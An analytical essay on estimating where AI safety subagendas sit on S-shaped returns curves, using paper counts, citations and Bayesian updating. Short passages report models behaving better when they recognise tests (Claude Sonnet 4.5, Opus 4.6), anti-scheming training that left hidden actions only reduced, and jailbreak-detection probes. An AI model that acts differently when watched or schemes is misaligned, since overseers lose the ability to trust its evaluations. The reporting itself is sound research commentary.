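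Adding the curves also assumes that progress in one subagenda can make up for a lack of progress in another. If safe AI needs all three, the least advanced one limits overall progress. By 2026, the field would then have achieved 12% of what it needs, although the total is at 67% of its ceiling.

### Conference papers by subagenda

The 2026 conference classification assigned each of its 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 subagendas.

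| Subagenda | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Ten others | 240 | 10% |

Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the leading agenda in 2023, but this doesn't mean that robustness research shrank. The conferences accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind before 2023, so at least 184 of the 298 robustness papers came out in 2023 or later.

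The ranking also depends on how the categories are divided. Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all deal with people who try to make a model misbehave, and together they have 783 papers, more than interpretability. Some of the apparent change of leader may have occurred because researchers moved from attacks on image classifiers to attacks on chatbots, and their papers now count as red-teaming. Combining the three categories in the yearly data would show whether interpretability still takes the lead. The counts are least useful for subagendas whose papers appear elsewhere, such as control, which has almost no papers at these conferences.

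### Citation clusters before 2022

For earlier years, the eight citation clusters that Toner and Acharya found give a rough history of three subagendas. The robustness clusters contain 6,154 papers, the interpretability clusters 5,004 and the reward learning clusters 4,039. In reward learning, a system works out what people want, for instance from their behaviour, instead of being given a fixed formula to maximise.

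Robustness has the clearest starting point, since its clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. Its two most-cited papers, from 2014 and 2015, introduced adversarial examples, and growth took off around 2017. Interpretability also grew fast in the second half of the 2010s. Its most-cited paper, from 2014, showed a way to see what happens inside an image-recognition network. Reward learning grew more steadily. Toner and Acharya suggest that this is because interest in robotics, where much of this work took place, was steadier than interest in deep learning. The three most-cited works on reward learning date from 2000, 2004 and 2009.

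They also suggest that part of the growth in interpretability may have had an outside cause, the European Union's 2016 privacy law (the GDPR), which seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The law could plausibly explain why the EU came a close second to the United States in interpretability. But the EU also came second in reward learning, which has little to do with explanations, so its rank is weak evidence. A better test would check whether European interpretability research sped up after 2016 by more than European research on other AI topics.

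Counts from the older interpretability clusters can't simply be joined to the recent counts, because the name now covers different work. One of the two clusters is about extracting decision rules from neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, started later. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history based on a database of events, grants and preprints, dates it to March 2020. So a new S-curve began under the name of a subagenda that already had thousands of papers.

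### Four subagendas on the same indicators

| | Growth | Building on earlier work | Agreement | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Took off about 2017, still growing after 2022 | Shared founding papers; use of later findings unmeasured | High on the topic | Defences still an open problem |
| Interpretability | Very fast | Widely shared tools, some of them disappointing | Joint problem list, dispute about methods | Useful in some audits, far from full understanding |
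| Scalable oversight | Moderate number of papers; lost a major team in 2024 | Unmeasured | Problem agreed, several rival methods | No settled measure |
| Agent foundations | Few papers; lost its main institution in 2024 | Some influence on later ideas about agency | No common agenda | Little progress, according to its former host |

Nobody has applied the citation and agreement tests to each subagenda separately, so most entries in the middle columns rest on indirect evidence.

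### Adversarial robustness

Toner and Acharya called robustness the clearest and most cohesive of their three areas. About 72% of the papers in its clusters are in a single cluster, which is almost entirely about adversarial examples. This fits a field that has agreed on its problem, but they also said the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn researchers away from related problems, which would mean the field agreed too early.

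The 2015 founding paper builds directly on the 2014 one and shares two authors with it. It had more than 6,000 citations by the time of their study, though many may be passing mentions.

The results are hard to place on a curve. Anwar and colleagues still listed resistance to jailbreaks as an open challenge in 2024, ten years after the first of the founding papers. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the older benchmarks of difficult fixed examples mostly followed general capability, so robustness research may have contributed little to gains there. It seems best to draw separate curves for attacks on image classifiers and attacks on language models. Work on image classifiers is old enough that its returns could be saturating, while work on language models started with chatbots and could be in any phase.

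### Interpretability and the move away from sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is growing fastest of the four agendas. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counted preprints that mention mechanistic interpretability or related methods, and found 69 in 2021, 81 in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. (The last number equals the conference total by coincidence.) The annual growth rate rose every year, from 17% in 2022 to 156% in 2025. Relabelling may account for some of this, but Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also describes an increase from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

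Researchers also agree on some things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presents one list of problems backed by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, several universities and other organisations. Two of the coauthors, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, later took part in the subagenda's most public change of direction, so the shared list did not settle which methods to use.

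The change concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break down the activity inside a language model into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept people can understand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, recognising harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. They expected detectors based on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the model's internal activity at one point.

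Instead, the linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on unfamiliar data, while detectors using a few SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The SAEs did help the team notice that only the harmless prompts in its data contained questions, which a detector could have exploited. Because of these results and other groups' negative findings, the team gave SAE research lower priority. It judged that the community had somewhat overinvested in the method, though it didn't think everyone should stop.

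Some of the supporting evidence is less independent than it seems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as spotting poor data. But Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both that paper and the DeepMind study. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), which shares no authors with the DeepMind team, tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

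Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that the detection experiment didn't test the main claims about SAEs, because even an SAE that broke the model's activity down perfectly might not produce a better detector. He thought that when a method that needs no interpretability does better, this should usually count against interpretability as a whole, not only SAEs. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind based on several kinds of evidence, including flaws in the SAEs.

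The disagreement affects how to draw the curves. If Nanda is right, one interpretability method now has low returns, and the rest of interpretability may be unaffected. If Marks is right about such comparisons, they lower the estimated slope for all of interpretability.

By the end of 2025 the team had gone further and given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers instead choose a practical task that stands in for a safety goal and try the simplest methods first. Nanda presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs reproduced a model's activity. It later concluded that it would have advanced much faster by testing them on practical tasks. SAE research was cumulative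 in that groups shared tools and improved one another's designs, but its usual measure of progress gave little indication of how useful those improvements were.

The team's main example of a useful result comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

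*A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes a later case, a method Anthropic published in May 2026 that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The method indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real use.

These are contributions to testing, but a few successes aren't enough to estimate the slope of the returns curve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs work in the pragmatic style, which gives a rough measure of effort, but nobody has counted the failures. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the whole approach, arguing that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, researchers will keep only the work that does so, even if it adds little understanding. The post also warns that a system for putting internal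 activity into words can make up the thoughts it reports.

Interpretability as a whole still looks like a subagenda in its accelerating phase when measured by activity. The number of preprints grew faster in 2025 than in any earlier year of the series, even as a leading team was moving away from one of the field's most popular methods. No one could have predicted that change from paper counts, which might take years to reflect it.

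### Scalable oversight

Arb Research treats the main approaches to scalable oversight as separate agendas. One uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Another has AI systems debate each other, on the theory that true claims are ultimately easier to defend than false ones. Others train models to explain themselves or one another. Researchers show no sign of having settled on one approach.

The clearest turning point was an organisational change in May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after the team's two leaders left. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes the team's closure as the loss of the subagenda's main institutional backer and says that researchers continued to pursue its goals in other projects. In one such project, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained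 models not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing their own goals. They reported in September 2025 that the training made hidden actions about 30 times rarer but did not eliminate them.

Whether that counts as a result for scalable oversight depends on how broadly one defines the term. The team's closure is weak evidence about returns, because losing researchers and computing power slows a subagenda's movement along its curve without changing the slope at its current position. Ren and colleagues also found that scores on a test used in oversight experiments closely follow general capability, which makes results hard to measure. The long-standing problem and the competing methods are consistent with a position either before the threshold or early in the accelerating phase, and counting papers can't show which.

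### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are, how they should make decisions, and what it would mean for one to be aligned. It was the main research focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2013. In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and had found politicians and the public more receptive than expected. The update says that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had made little progress relative to what was needed.

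MIRI had changed direction before. Between 2017 and 2020 it mainly pursued an engineering-heavy programme, which it then judged to have largely failed. It continued some agent foundations work on a smaller scale, but announced in its June 2024 newsletter that it was parting ways with the team (MIRI, 2024). An employee commented that the leadership did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though the employee still thought it was good that the research existed.

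The work continued with less support. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported that he was back at his research but had not yet secured funding. Former members applied for funding through a new network called AFFINE, which received only small amounts. People who had discussed the team's future thought its members should probably follow their own directions instead of trying to agree on one agenda. ALTER (2026), an Israeli organisation, reports that Vanessa Kosoy and her team have funding until about the end of 2027, partly from British government bodies.

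In a comment under the fundraising post by MIRI (2025), a MIRI employee calls the former team a clear success whose ideas have become foundational to later discussions of agency. An employee has an obvious reason to think so, but one could check the claim by tracing which later papers and posts use the team's findings. The lack of a common agenda and the few agreed results fit the pre-threshold phase better than saturation, but they would also fit a line of research that never has a steep phase.

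### Subagendas that share people and tools

Progress in one subagenda often depends on effort put into others, which separate curves leave out. For example, when interpretability researchers corrected the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benefit went to evaluations. Suppose one unit of effort in interpretability adds 2 points there and 3 points in evaluations. The interpretability curve would show a marginal return of 2, although the total return is 5. The evaluations curve would rise by 3 points with no extra work on evaluations, which would inflate its slope.

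Some researchers also work in several subagendas. Arb Research lists Nanda under both lie detection and monitoring a model's internal concepts, and he appears again in the *Pragmatic interpretability* entry. If 100 people each count as full-time in two subagendas, the curves show 200 FTEs. The analyst should split each person's time among subagendas so that the shares add up to one, and do the same with papers that belong to several subagendas.

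Money is harder to divide by agenda. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* assigns only $1.04 million in itemised grants to interpretability, and calculates that the subagenda receives 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from that funding. That sum can't have paid for 657 preprints in a single year. Companies and universities pay for much of the research through salaries that grant databases don't record, so the ratio reflects who funds interpretability more than it reflects the returns.

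The overlap also means that the four subagendas don't provide four independent pieces of evidence. If a new language model makes all of them grow, the four increases share one outside cause. If a team moves from interpretability to evaluations, the fall in one and the rise in the other both come from that move. Separate curves are still useful, but the analyst should record the main spillovers and transfers between them, and estimate the return to the whole field before recommending where to send people.

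### Small samples

Splitting the field by agenda also leaves less data for each estimate. Arb Research's 2025 review divides about 800 links among roughly 70 agendas, an average of about 11 each. Agent foundations has 27 papers at the three conferences over eight years.

If a subagenda grows from 100 papers to 200, the underlying growth could be anywhere from about 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold, allowing for chance alone. If it grows from 3 papers to 6, the range runs from roughly a halving to an eightfold increase, so that doubling is hardly evidence of growth.

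An analyst can reduce this problem by combining each small subagenda's own growth with the average for all of them:

estimate = k × own growth + (1 − k) × average growth, where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Growth here means the natural logarithm of the ratio between two years' counts. Its chance variance, σ², is about 1/a + 1/b for counts of a and b, and τ² is the variance in true growth between subagendas. Suppose a subagenda falls from 6 papers to 3 while the average subagenda doubles, and τ² is 0.25. Then σ² is 0.5 and k, the weight on the subagenda's own growth, is one third, so the estimate is growth of about 26%. With counts of 600 and 300, k would be 0.98 and the estimate would stay close to a halving.

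Pulling subagendas towards their average works only if they are reasonably alike. Doing so for agent foundations would be a mistake if its main institution had just closed the programme, because the analyst would then have a specific reason to expect a fall.

### Why a subagenda shrinks

Researchers may leave a subagenda because they have exhausted it, because they gave up too early, or because they now do the same work under another name.

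| Explanation | Before the decline | After the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted | Results per researcher fall | Those who stay find little more |
| Abandoned too early | Money, leaders or deadlines change, but results per researcher do not fall | People who return make progress |
| Renamed | Authors start using new terms | The same people continue with the same methods |

Reward modelling, which trains a model to predict what people will approve of, is an example of renaming. Its last event in the database of *A Genealogy of AI Safety* is from 2017, but the approach became the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way to train commercial models. A search for RLHF and related terms finds 25 preprints in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. An analyst who searched only for the old name would conclude that the subagenda had ended, when it had become part of mainstream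 machine learning. Counting all of the later papers as safety research would overstate the amount of safety work, because many of them aim only to make products better.

Agent foundations was more nearly abandoned, though not necessarily too early. MIRI left mainly because it thought there was too little time. If a subagenda needs 20 years to reach its threshold and people expect dangerous AI within ten, leaving is reasonable even if the later returns would be excellent. MIRI's departure is then evidence of how soon it expected dangerous AI, but weak evidence about the slope of the returns curve.

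Low returns from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) so far could mean that the method is near its ceiling or that it needs a better design. Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They noted that Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training method, had substantially reduced two known problems. Following a small group that keeps working on SAEs would help to decide between the two explanations, provided the group tests its SAEs every year on the same practical tasks and against the best simple methods. If the performance gap hardly changes after several redesigns, a ceiling becomes the more likely explanation.

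### When to split

There is no natural list of subagendas. *Methodology*, which explains how Arb Research made its review, says that an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims or a group of leaders and collaborators. In 2025, Arb Research split and merged many agendas. It also replaced the previous year's main division, between control and understanding, with one between black-box methods and methods that look inside the model. These changes make sense for a guide to current research, but a subagenda can't have a meaningful growth rate if its boundaries move every year.

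A practical rule is to split a field, or a subagenda, only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The analyst can apply one written definition of each part to every year.
2. Each part has about 30 papers a year or more. If one part starts with 28 papers and doubles while another stays at 28, the difference is only just larger than chance would usually produce.
3. Most people and most references to safety work stay within one part. Two thirds is a reasonable cut-off, though any number is a convention.
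4. The parts differ on at least two indicators, one of which measures results, and a funder or researcher could choose between them.

The last condition prevents an analyst from dividing a field repeatedly until some part shows the expected phase. It also helps to choose the split using data up to a given year, then check whether the difference persists in the next year.

Interpretability is large enough to meet the second condition for having its own curve. Scalable oversight is borderline. If it made up a constant 7% of conference safety papers, it had about 26 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Agent foundations is too small, and for subagendas of that size, interviewing researchers and following a few important results over time is better than fitting a curve. Sparse autoencoders probably deserve a curve separate from the rest of interpretability, because a funder can support either without the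 other and their practical results can be compared directly. However, researchers use sparse autoencoders alongside so many other methods that the third condition may not hold. Checking it would require counting how many people work on both sparse autoencoders and the rest of interpretability.

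## Reading signals that conflict or fit several phases

The indicators are unlikely to agree, whether an analyst draws one returns curve for AI safety or a separate one for interpretability. Some fit more than one phase. In the table, P/A marks indicators that help separate the pre-threshold phase from the accelerating phase, and A/S marks those that help separate the accelerating phase from the saturating phase.

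| Indicator | Pre-threshold | Accelerating | Saturating | Commonest false reading | Separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in safety's share of papers | Slow or erratic | Speeds up | Slows | A surge of money looks like progress | Both, weakly |
| Early citations per paper, relative to similar topics | Low | Highest | Falling | Papers too new to have citations look unimportant | A/S, weakly |
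| Co-authorship network | α near 1, many separate groups | α above 1, one group absorbs the others | One large group | Large teams look like shared questions | P/A |
| Use of earlier findings | Rare | Rising | Common | Passing mentions look like use | P/A |
| Independent tests of central claims | Rare | More frequent | Common | A lack of failed replications looks like reliability | P/A |
| The 50 most-cited works | No stable core | A core forms, but new works keep entering | Hardly change | A young field's good core looks like stagnation | A/S |
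| Time to independence | Long | Falling | Long or rising | A shortage of mentors looks like more to learn | Both, if the trend is known |
| Agreement on open problems | Low | Rising as researchers solve problems | High, with few new problems | Shared funders look like shared evidence | P/A |
| Absolute results per unit of effort | Low, beginning to rise | Rising | Falling | More capable models look like safer ones | A/S |
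| Separate curves for subagendas | None has taken off | Several are rising | Most are flattening and no new ones start | A renamed subagenda looks exhausted | A/S |

An analyst can compute most of the P/A indicators from papers alone. Telling the accelerating phase from the saturating one is harder, because the best indicator for it, results per unit of effort, has no accepted measure in AI safety. Research forecasting in other fields has the same gap. In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) forecast the growth of about 100,000 research communities but acknowledge having no indicators for when a community is about to mature or decline.

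*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) gives some support to the row on citations. In the 72 fields it covers, papers received the most citations shortly before the field reached its largest share of all preprints. But that share measures a field's size, and returns may peak earlier or later.

### How much a signal can tell

Intelligence analysts also have to choose between explanations that fit much of the same evidence. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) recommends a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares weak evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. Evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis doesn't help an analyst choose between them.

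Research productivity measured as a growth rate, for example, falls in all three phases of a logistic curve, but an analyst who already suspected saturation could easily mistake the fall for confirmation. Dhami et al. (2019) describe the table as a way to avoid this kind of confirmation bias.

Heuer mostly uses pluses and minuses, and favours the hypothesis with the fewest minuses. The chapter also suggests a numerical version, in which the analyst estimates, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. These probabilities are the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

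### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a phase after the analyst has seen a signal:

P(phase | signal) = P(phase) × P(signal | phase) / total

The total is the sum of P(phase) × P(signal | phase) over all phases, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the analyst starts by giving each phase equal probability, then sees a signal that has a 20% chance of appearing in the pre-threshold phase, 60% in the accelerating phase and 30% in the saturating phase.

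| | Pre-threshold | Accelerating | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of the signal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After one signal | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| After a second, independent signal of the same strength | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

The rule also handles signals that are ambiguous on their own. Suppose newcomers take a long time to become independent, and the chance of seeing this is 60% in the pre-threshold phase, 20% in the accelerating phase and 60% in the saturating phase. With equal priors, the probabilities of the three phases become 0.43, 0.14 and 0.43. Suppose the co-authorship network is also well connected, which has a chance of 20%, 80% and 90% in the same three phases. If the two signals are independent, the probabilities become 0.15, 0.20 and 0.66. Neither signal could have identified saturation alone, because slow independence is equally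 likely in the pre-threshold phase and a well-connected network is almost as likely in the accelerating phase.

These chances are invented, and for AI safety an analyst would have to estimate them from other fields or from judgement. With enough past cases, the analyst could instead fit a statistical model to estimate the weights. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* takes this approach with similar inputs, including a topic's recent growth, influx of scientists, cohesion and age of references.

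### Signals with a common cause

The second update in the table is justified only if the signals are independent within each phase. If a wave of funding produced both signals, and would have done so in any phase, the second was certain once the first had appeared, so its probability is 100% in every column and the phase probabilities stay at 0.18, 0.55 and 0.27.

Most real cases lie in between. The analyst should ask how likely the second signal is in each phase, given that the first has appeared. If the answers are 70%, 80% and 70%, the second update hardly changes the probabilities, giving 0.17, 0.58 and 0.25.

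Each outside cause of growth in AI safety research can therefore shift several of the table's indicators at once. Money raises the number of papers and brings in newcomers faster than mentors. Researchers who move between companies connect the co-authorship network and may spread the same opinions about open problems. Gaps in the data can do the same. If a database omits forum posts, the field will seem both less connected and less cumulative, and the analyst may count one omission as two signs of the pre-threshold phase.

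An analyst can test whether indicators share a cause by changing the suspected cause and checking which indicators change. If adding forum posts changes both the network and the citation chains, those two indicators belong in one group. The analyst then updates once for the group, using the probability of seeing that combination of readings in each phase.

### A procedure

1. List the hypotheses. For each indicator, write down its expected value under each of them, and how likely different readings would be, before looking at the data. Date the document and don't change it afterwards.
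2. Group the indicators by common cause.
3. Compute the probabilities under both the narrow and the broad definition of AI safety.
4. Repeat the calculation with different priors, and leave out each group in turn to see whether the verdict depends on it.
5. Report the range of results, not only the middle one.
6. Name an observation that would change the verdict, and when it should be available. For example, a verdict of "accelerating" might change if experts who rate papers without knowing their dates find fewer useful results per FTE in each of the next two years.

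Equal priors are only one possible starting point. Sandberg and colleagues note that data from an S-shaped curve mostly lie close to zero or close to the ceiling, so halfway up is in a sense the least likely place to be. With the signals from the first example, the priors matter a good deal:

| Priors | After one signal | After two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.18, 0.55, 0.27 | 0.08, 0.73, 0.18 |
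| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.36, 0.55, 0.09 | 0.17, 0.77, 0.06 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.05, 0.47, 0.47 | 0.02, 0.65, 0.33 |

After one signal, the probability of the accelerating phase is between 0.47 and 0.55 for all three sets of priors, but the probability of saturation ranges from 0.09 to 0.47. Someone who mainly wants to know whether AI safety is saturating would have learned very little.

### Testing the method on past fields

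An analyst can test the method on fields whose later course is known. The analyst would choose fields that existed in, say, 2005, compute the indicators from what was available then, and compare the resulting probabilities with what happened. A simple score is the sum of squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, where the true phase counts as 1 and the others as 0. The forecast of 0.08, 0.73 and 0.18 scores 0.11 if the field was accelerating and 1.21 if it was saturating. Giving all three phases equal probability always scores 0.67, so a method that averages more than that is worse than guessing equally.

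Most existing tests check forecasts of a field's size. Klavans and colleagues counted a community as growing exceptionally if its share of all papers rose by more than 8% a year, and scored their forecasts with a measure from weather forecasting:

score = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

A forecaster who is right about one predicted storm in three and misses half of the real ones scores 25%. That is roughly the state of the art for storms three days ahead. The forecasts for communities with at least 20 papers a year reached 25% in six of nine broad fields. Testing a method for locating fields on a returns curve would require fields with a measured outcome, such as crop yields or chip density, and there are far fewer of those.

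**Knowledge of the future** can leak into such a test. Klavans and colleagues grouped papers into communities partly by later citations, and trust their forecasts less where this happened. Databases also add and revise old records. Using a language model to classify papers from 2005 would add another leak, because the training data of a 2026 model may show which topics succeeded.

**The comparison with chance** matters as much. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) proposes fixing in advance the date, the list of candidates, the rule for judging success, and a comparison with random picks from the same candidates. Gracia applied this to a tool for detecting biomedical topics about to triple in size. Of its 120 picks, 85 succeeded, about 47 times the 1.8 successes expected from random picks among all topics. The tool first narrows the field to promising candidates, and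 random picks from those would have produced 26.7 successes, so its final ranking is only about three times better than chance.

Even that result is provisional, because Gracia already knew the outcomes when developing the tool and has not published how it works. The better test is six sealed lists of predictions, which are due to be judged in 2029 and 2030. Gracia wrote down three possible conclusions beforehand, including that the earlier success came from hindsight. An analyst could do the same for AI safety now by sealing a verdict on each subagenda and checking it in three years.

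#### Fields that did not survive

Almost any early signal will look reliable when tested only on fields that did well. Suppose that 20 of 100 young fields flourished and 80 failed, and that 18 of the successes and 48 of the failures grew rapidly early on. A study of only the successful fields would find rapid early growth in 90% of them. But of all 66 fields that grew rapidly, only 27% flourished.

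Polywater, a supposed new form of water, shows how convincing a failed field can look. According to Ackermann's *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (2006), publications on it rose from 20 in 1968 to 132 in 1970, then fell to 5 in 1974. The 6.6-fold rise in two years is close to the 7.4-fold rise in safety papers at the three main conferences between 2023 and 2025. This doesn't suggest that AI safety will collapse, but it shows that growth alone proves little. Ackermann lists rapid growth and a few founding papers among the marks of a failed field, but compares polywater and cold fusion only with science on average. Early research on pulsars, which are real, also had both features.

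Many datasets leave out such failures. Singh and colleagues started with 175 fields and kept only those with at least ten years of activity and a single peak at least three years from either end of the data. This excluded fields that were still growing or had revived. *BackTrend* (2026), a benchmark for spotting early signs of scientific trends, starts from topics that later became frequent and works backwards. It can show how many successes a method would have caught, but not how many false alarms.

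The biomedical subfields that Kang and colleagues studied are more useful because they include thousands that collapsed. The collapsed subfields had received more citations than expected beforehand, and more than 80% of them still acknowledged new grants afterwards. An analyst who treated citations or funding as a sign of health would have misjudged many of them just before the collapse and for some time after it.

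### When funders watch the indicators

If funders start rewarding subagendas that seem to be accelerating, researchers will have a reason to make theirs look that way. This is Goodhart's law, which *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper's examples include New York police manipulating crime reports to improve their statistics. *Gaming the Metrics?* (2025) argues that publication and citation counts stop being reliable once universities tie them to rankings.

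More elaborate measures can also be gamed. One tool measures how far a researcher's citations come from outside their own circle, and its developer lists ways to cheat it in *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026). Researchers could publish under several versions of their name, arrange to exchange citations with strangers, or stop citing relevant work by their co-authors. In AI safety, researchers could make the co-authorship network denser by adding names to papers, and friendly teams could replicate one another's surest results.

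No single researcher controls an indicator for the whole of AI safety, but a few groups could change the result for a subagenda with 30 papers a year. It helps to use measures that are hard to fake, such as blind ratings of randomly chosen papers, and to avoid using the indicators to judge individuals. The developer of the citation tool also relies on warnings and restricted uses, but accepts that determined people will get around such safeguards.

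An indicator can still be useful when fields game it, and the effect of gaming is easy to calculate. If the signal has chances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 of appearing in the three phases, and half of the fields that would not have shown it now fake it, the chances become 0.6, 0.8 and 0.65. Seeing the signal then raises the probability of the accelerating phase to only 0.39, not 0.55. If the signal is absent, the probabilities of the three phases are still 0.42, 0.21 and 0.37, so a bad result on an indicator that a field had every reason to manipulate is as informative as it would be without gaming.

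### If the curve is not S-shaped

The three phases exist only if returns to AI safety research follow an S-shaped curve, and they may not. Returns could diminish from the start, as in the argument for logarithmic returns, which would make the curve smooth and concave. Progress could also come in jumps, with long flat stretches between discoveries. An analyst who ignores these possibilities will divide all of the probability among the three phases.

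Suppose all five hypotheses start out equally likely, and the signal from the first example has a 40% chance of appearing if the curve is concave and a 50% chance if it has jumps.

| Hypothesis | Chance of the signal | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, pre-threshold | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| S-shaped, accelerating | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| S-shaped, saturating | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Concave | 0.4 | 0.20 |
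| Jumps | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The accelerating phase is still the most likely, but its probability has dropped from 0.55 to 0.30. The saturating and concave hypotheses both imply falling returns, and their combined probability is 0.35.

A sustained rise in absolute results per unit of effort would rule out a concave curve. A fall would be consistent with either a concave curve or a saturating S, but one can distinguish them by the gain from each further doubling of effort. The distinction matters to a large funder, who might still do a great deal of good in a field with logarithmic returns.

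Jumps are harder to detect in advance, since a flat stretch before a discovery looks like saturation. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) models AI research as a series of logistic cycles. It treats each distinct noun in the literature as an idea and counts how many are active. Within a cycle, the count eventually falls below the logistic curve, until a breakthrough raises the ceiling and starts a new cycle. The count measures the variety of ideas, not their value, so returns may not follow the same pattern. But an analyst late in a cycle could correctly observe falling returns and wrongly conclude that the field was nearly finished.

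Data on research communities suggest that revivals happen but are seldom large. Among communities in Klavans and colleagues' data that in 2011 were more than five years past their largest share of publications, 3.9% reached a new maximum in 2012. Many were small, so chance probably explains some of these revivals. Of the 13,150 communities with at least 20 papers a year that were more than five years past their peak in 2013, only 4 grew exceptionally over the next three years.

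### How certain the answer must be

No fixed level of confidence is right for every decision, because the level needed depends on how much each option would achieve in each phase. Sandberg and colleagues point out that businesses and governments could never act if they waited for the standard of proof that scientists can demand.

On the earlier example curve, a funder who can bring in 600 researchers would add about 45 points if the field has 400 or 1,000 researchers, but only 4.5 if it has 1,600. If the same money would do 20 points' worth of good elsewhere, the funder should choose AI safety unless the probability of saturation is above 62%. If the alternative is worth 40 points, the cut-off drops to about 12%.

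The calculation differs for a single researcher, who would add 0.125 points at the inflection point but only 0.023 in a field of 400 or 1,600. If their other option is worth 0.08 points, they should join only if the probability that the field is near the inflection point is above 56%. If we treat the accelerating phase in the first example as the inflection point, that probability is 55% with one signal and 73% with two independent signals. The researcher's decision therefore depends on whether the signals share a cause.

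The consequences of a wrong decision also matter. Kang and colleagues found that researchers who entered a subfield shortly before it collapsed published less over the next five and ten years than those who had entered earlier. Earlier entrants may differ in other ways, but a career is still harder to reverse than a one-year grant, so it makes sense to require a larger expected gain before committing to a career.

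Better measurement is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision. After one signal, the funder's probability of saturation is 27%. A new observation three times as likely under saturation as in the other phases would raise it only to 53%, still below the funder's 62% cut-off, so the funder has no reason to wait for it. The researcher does have a reason to wait, because their probability is 55% and a rise to 56% would reach their cut-off.
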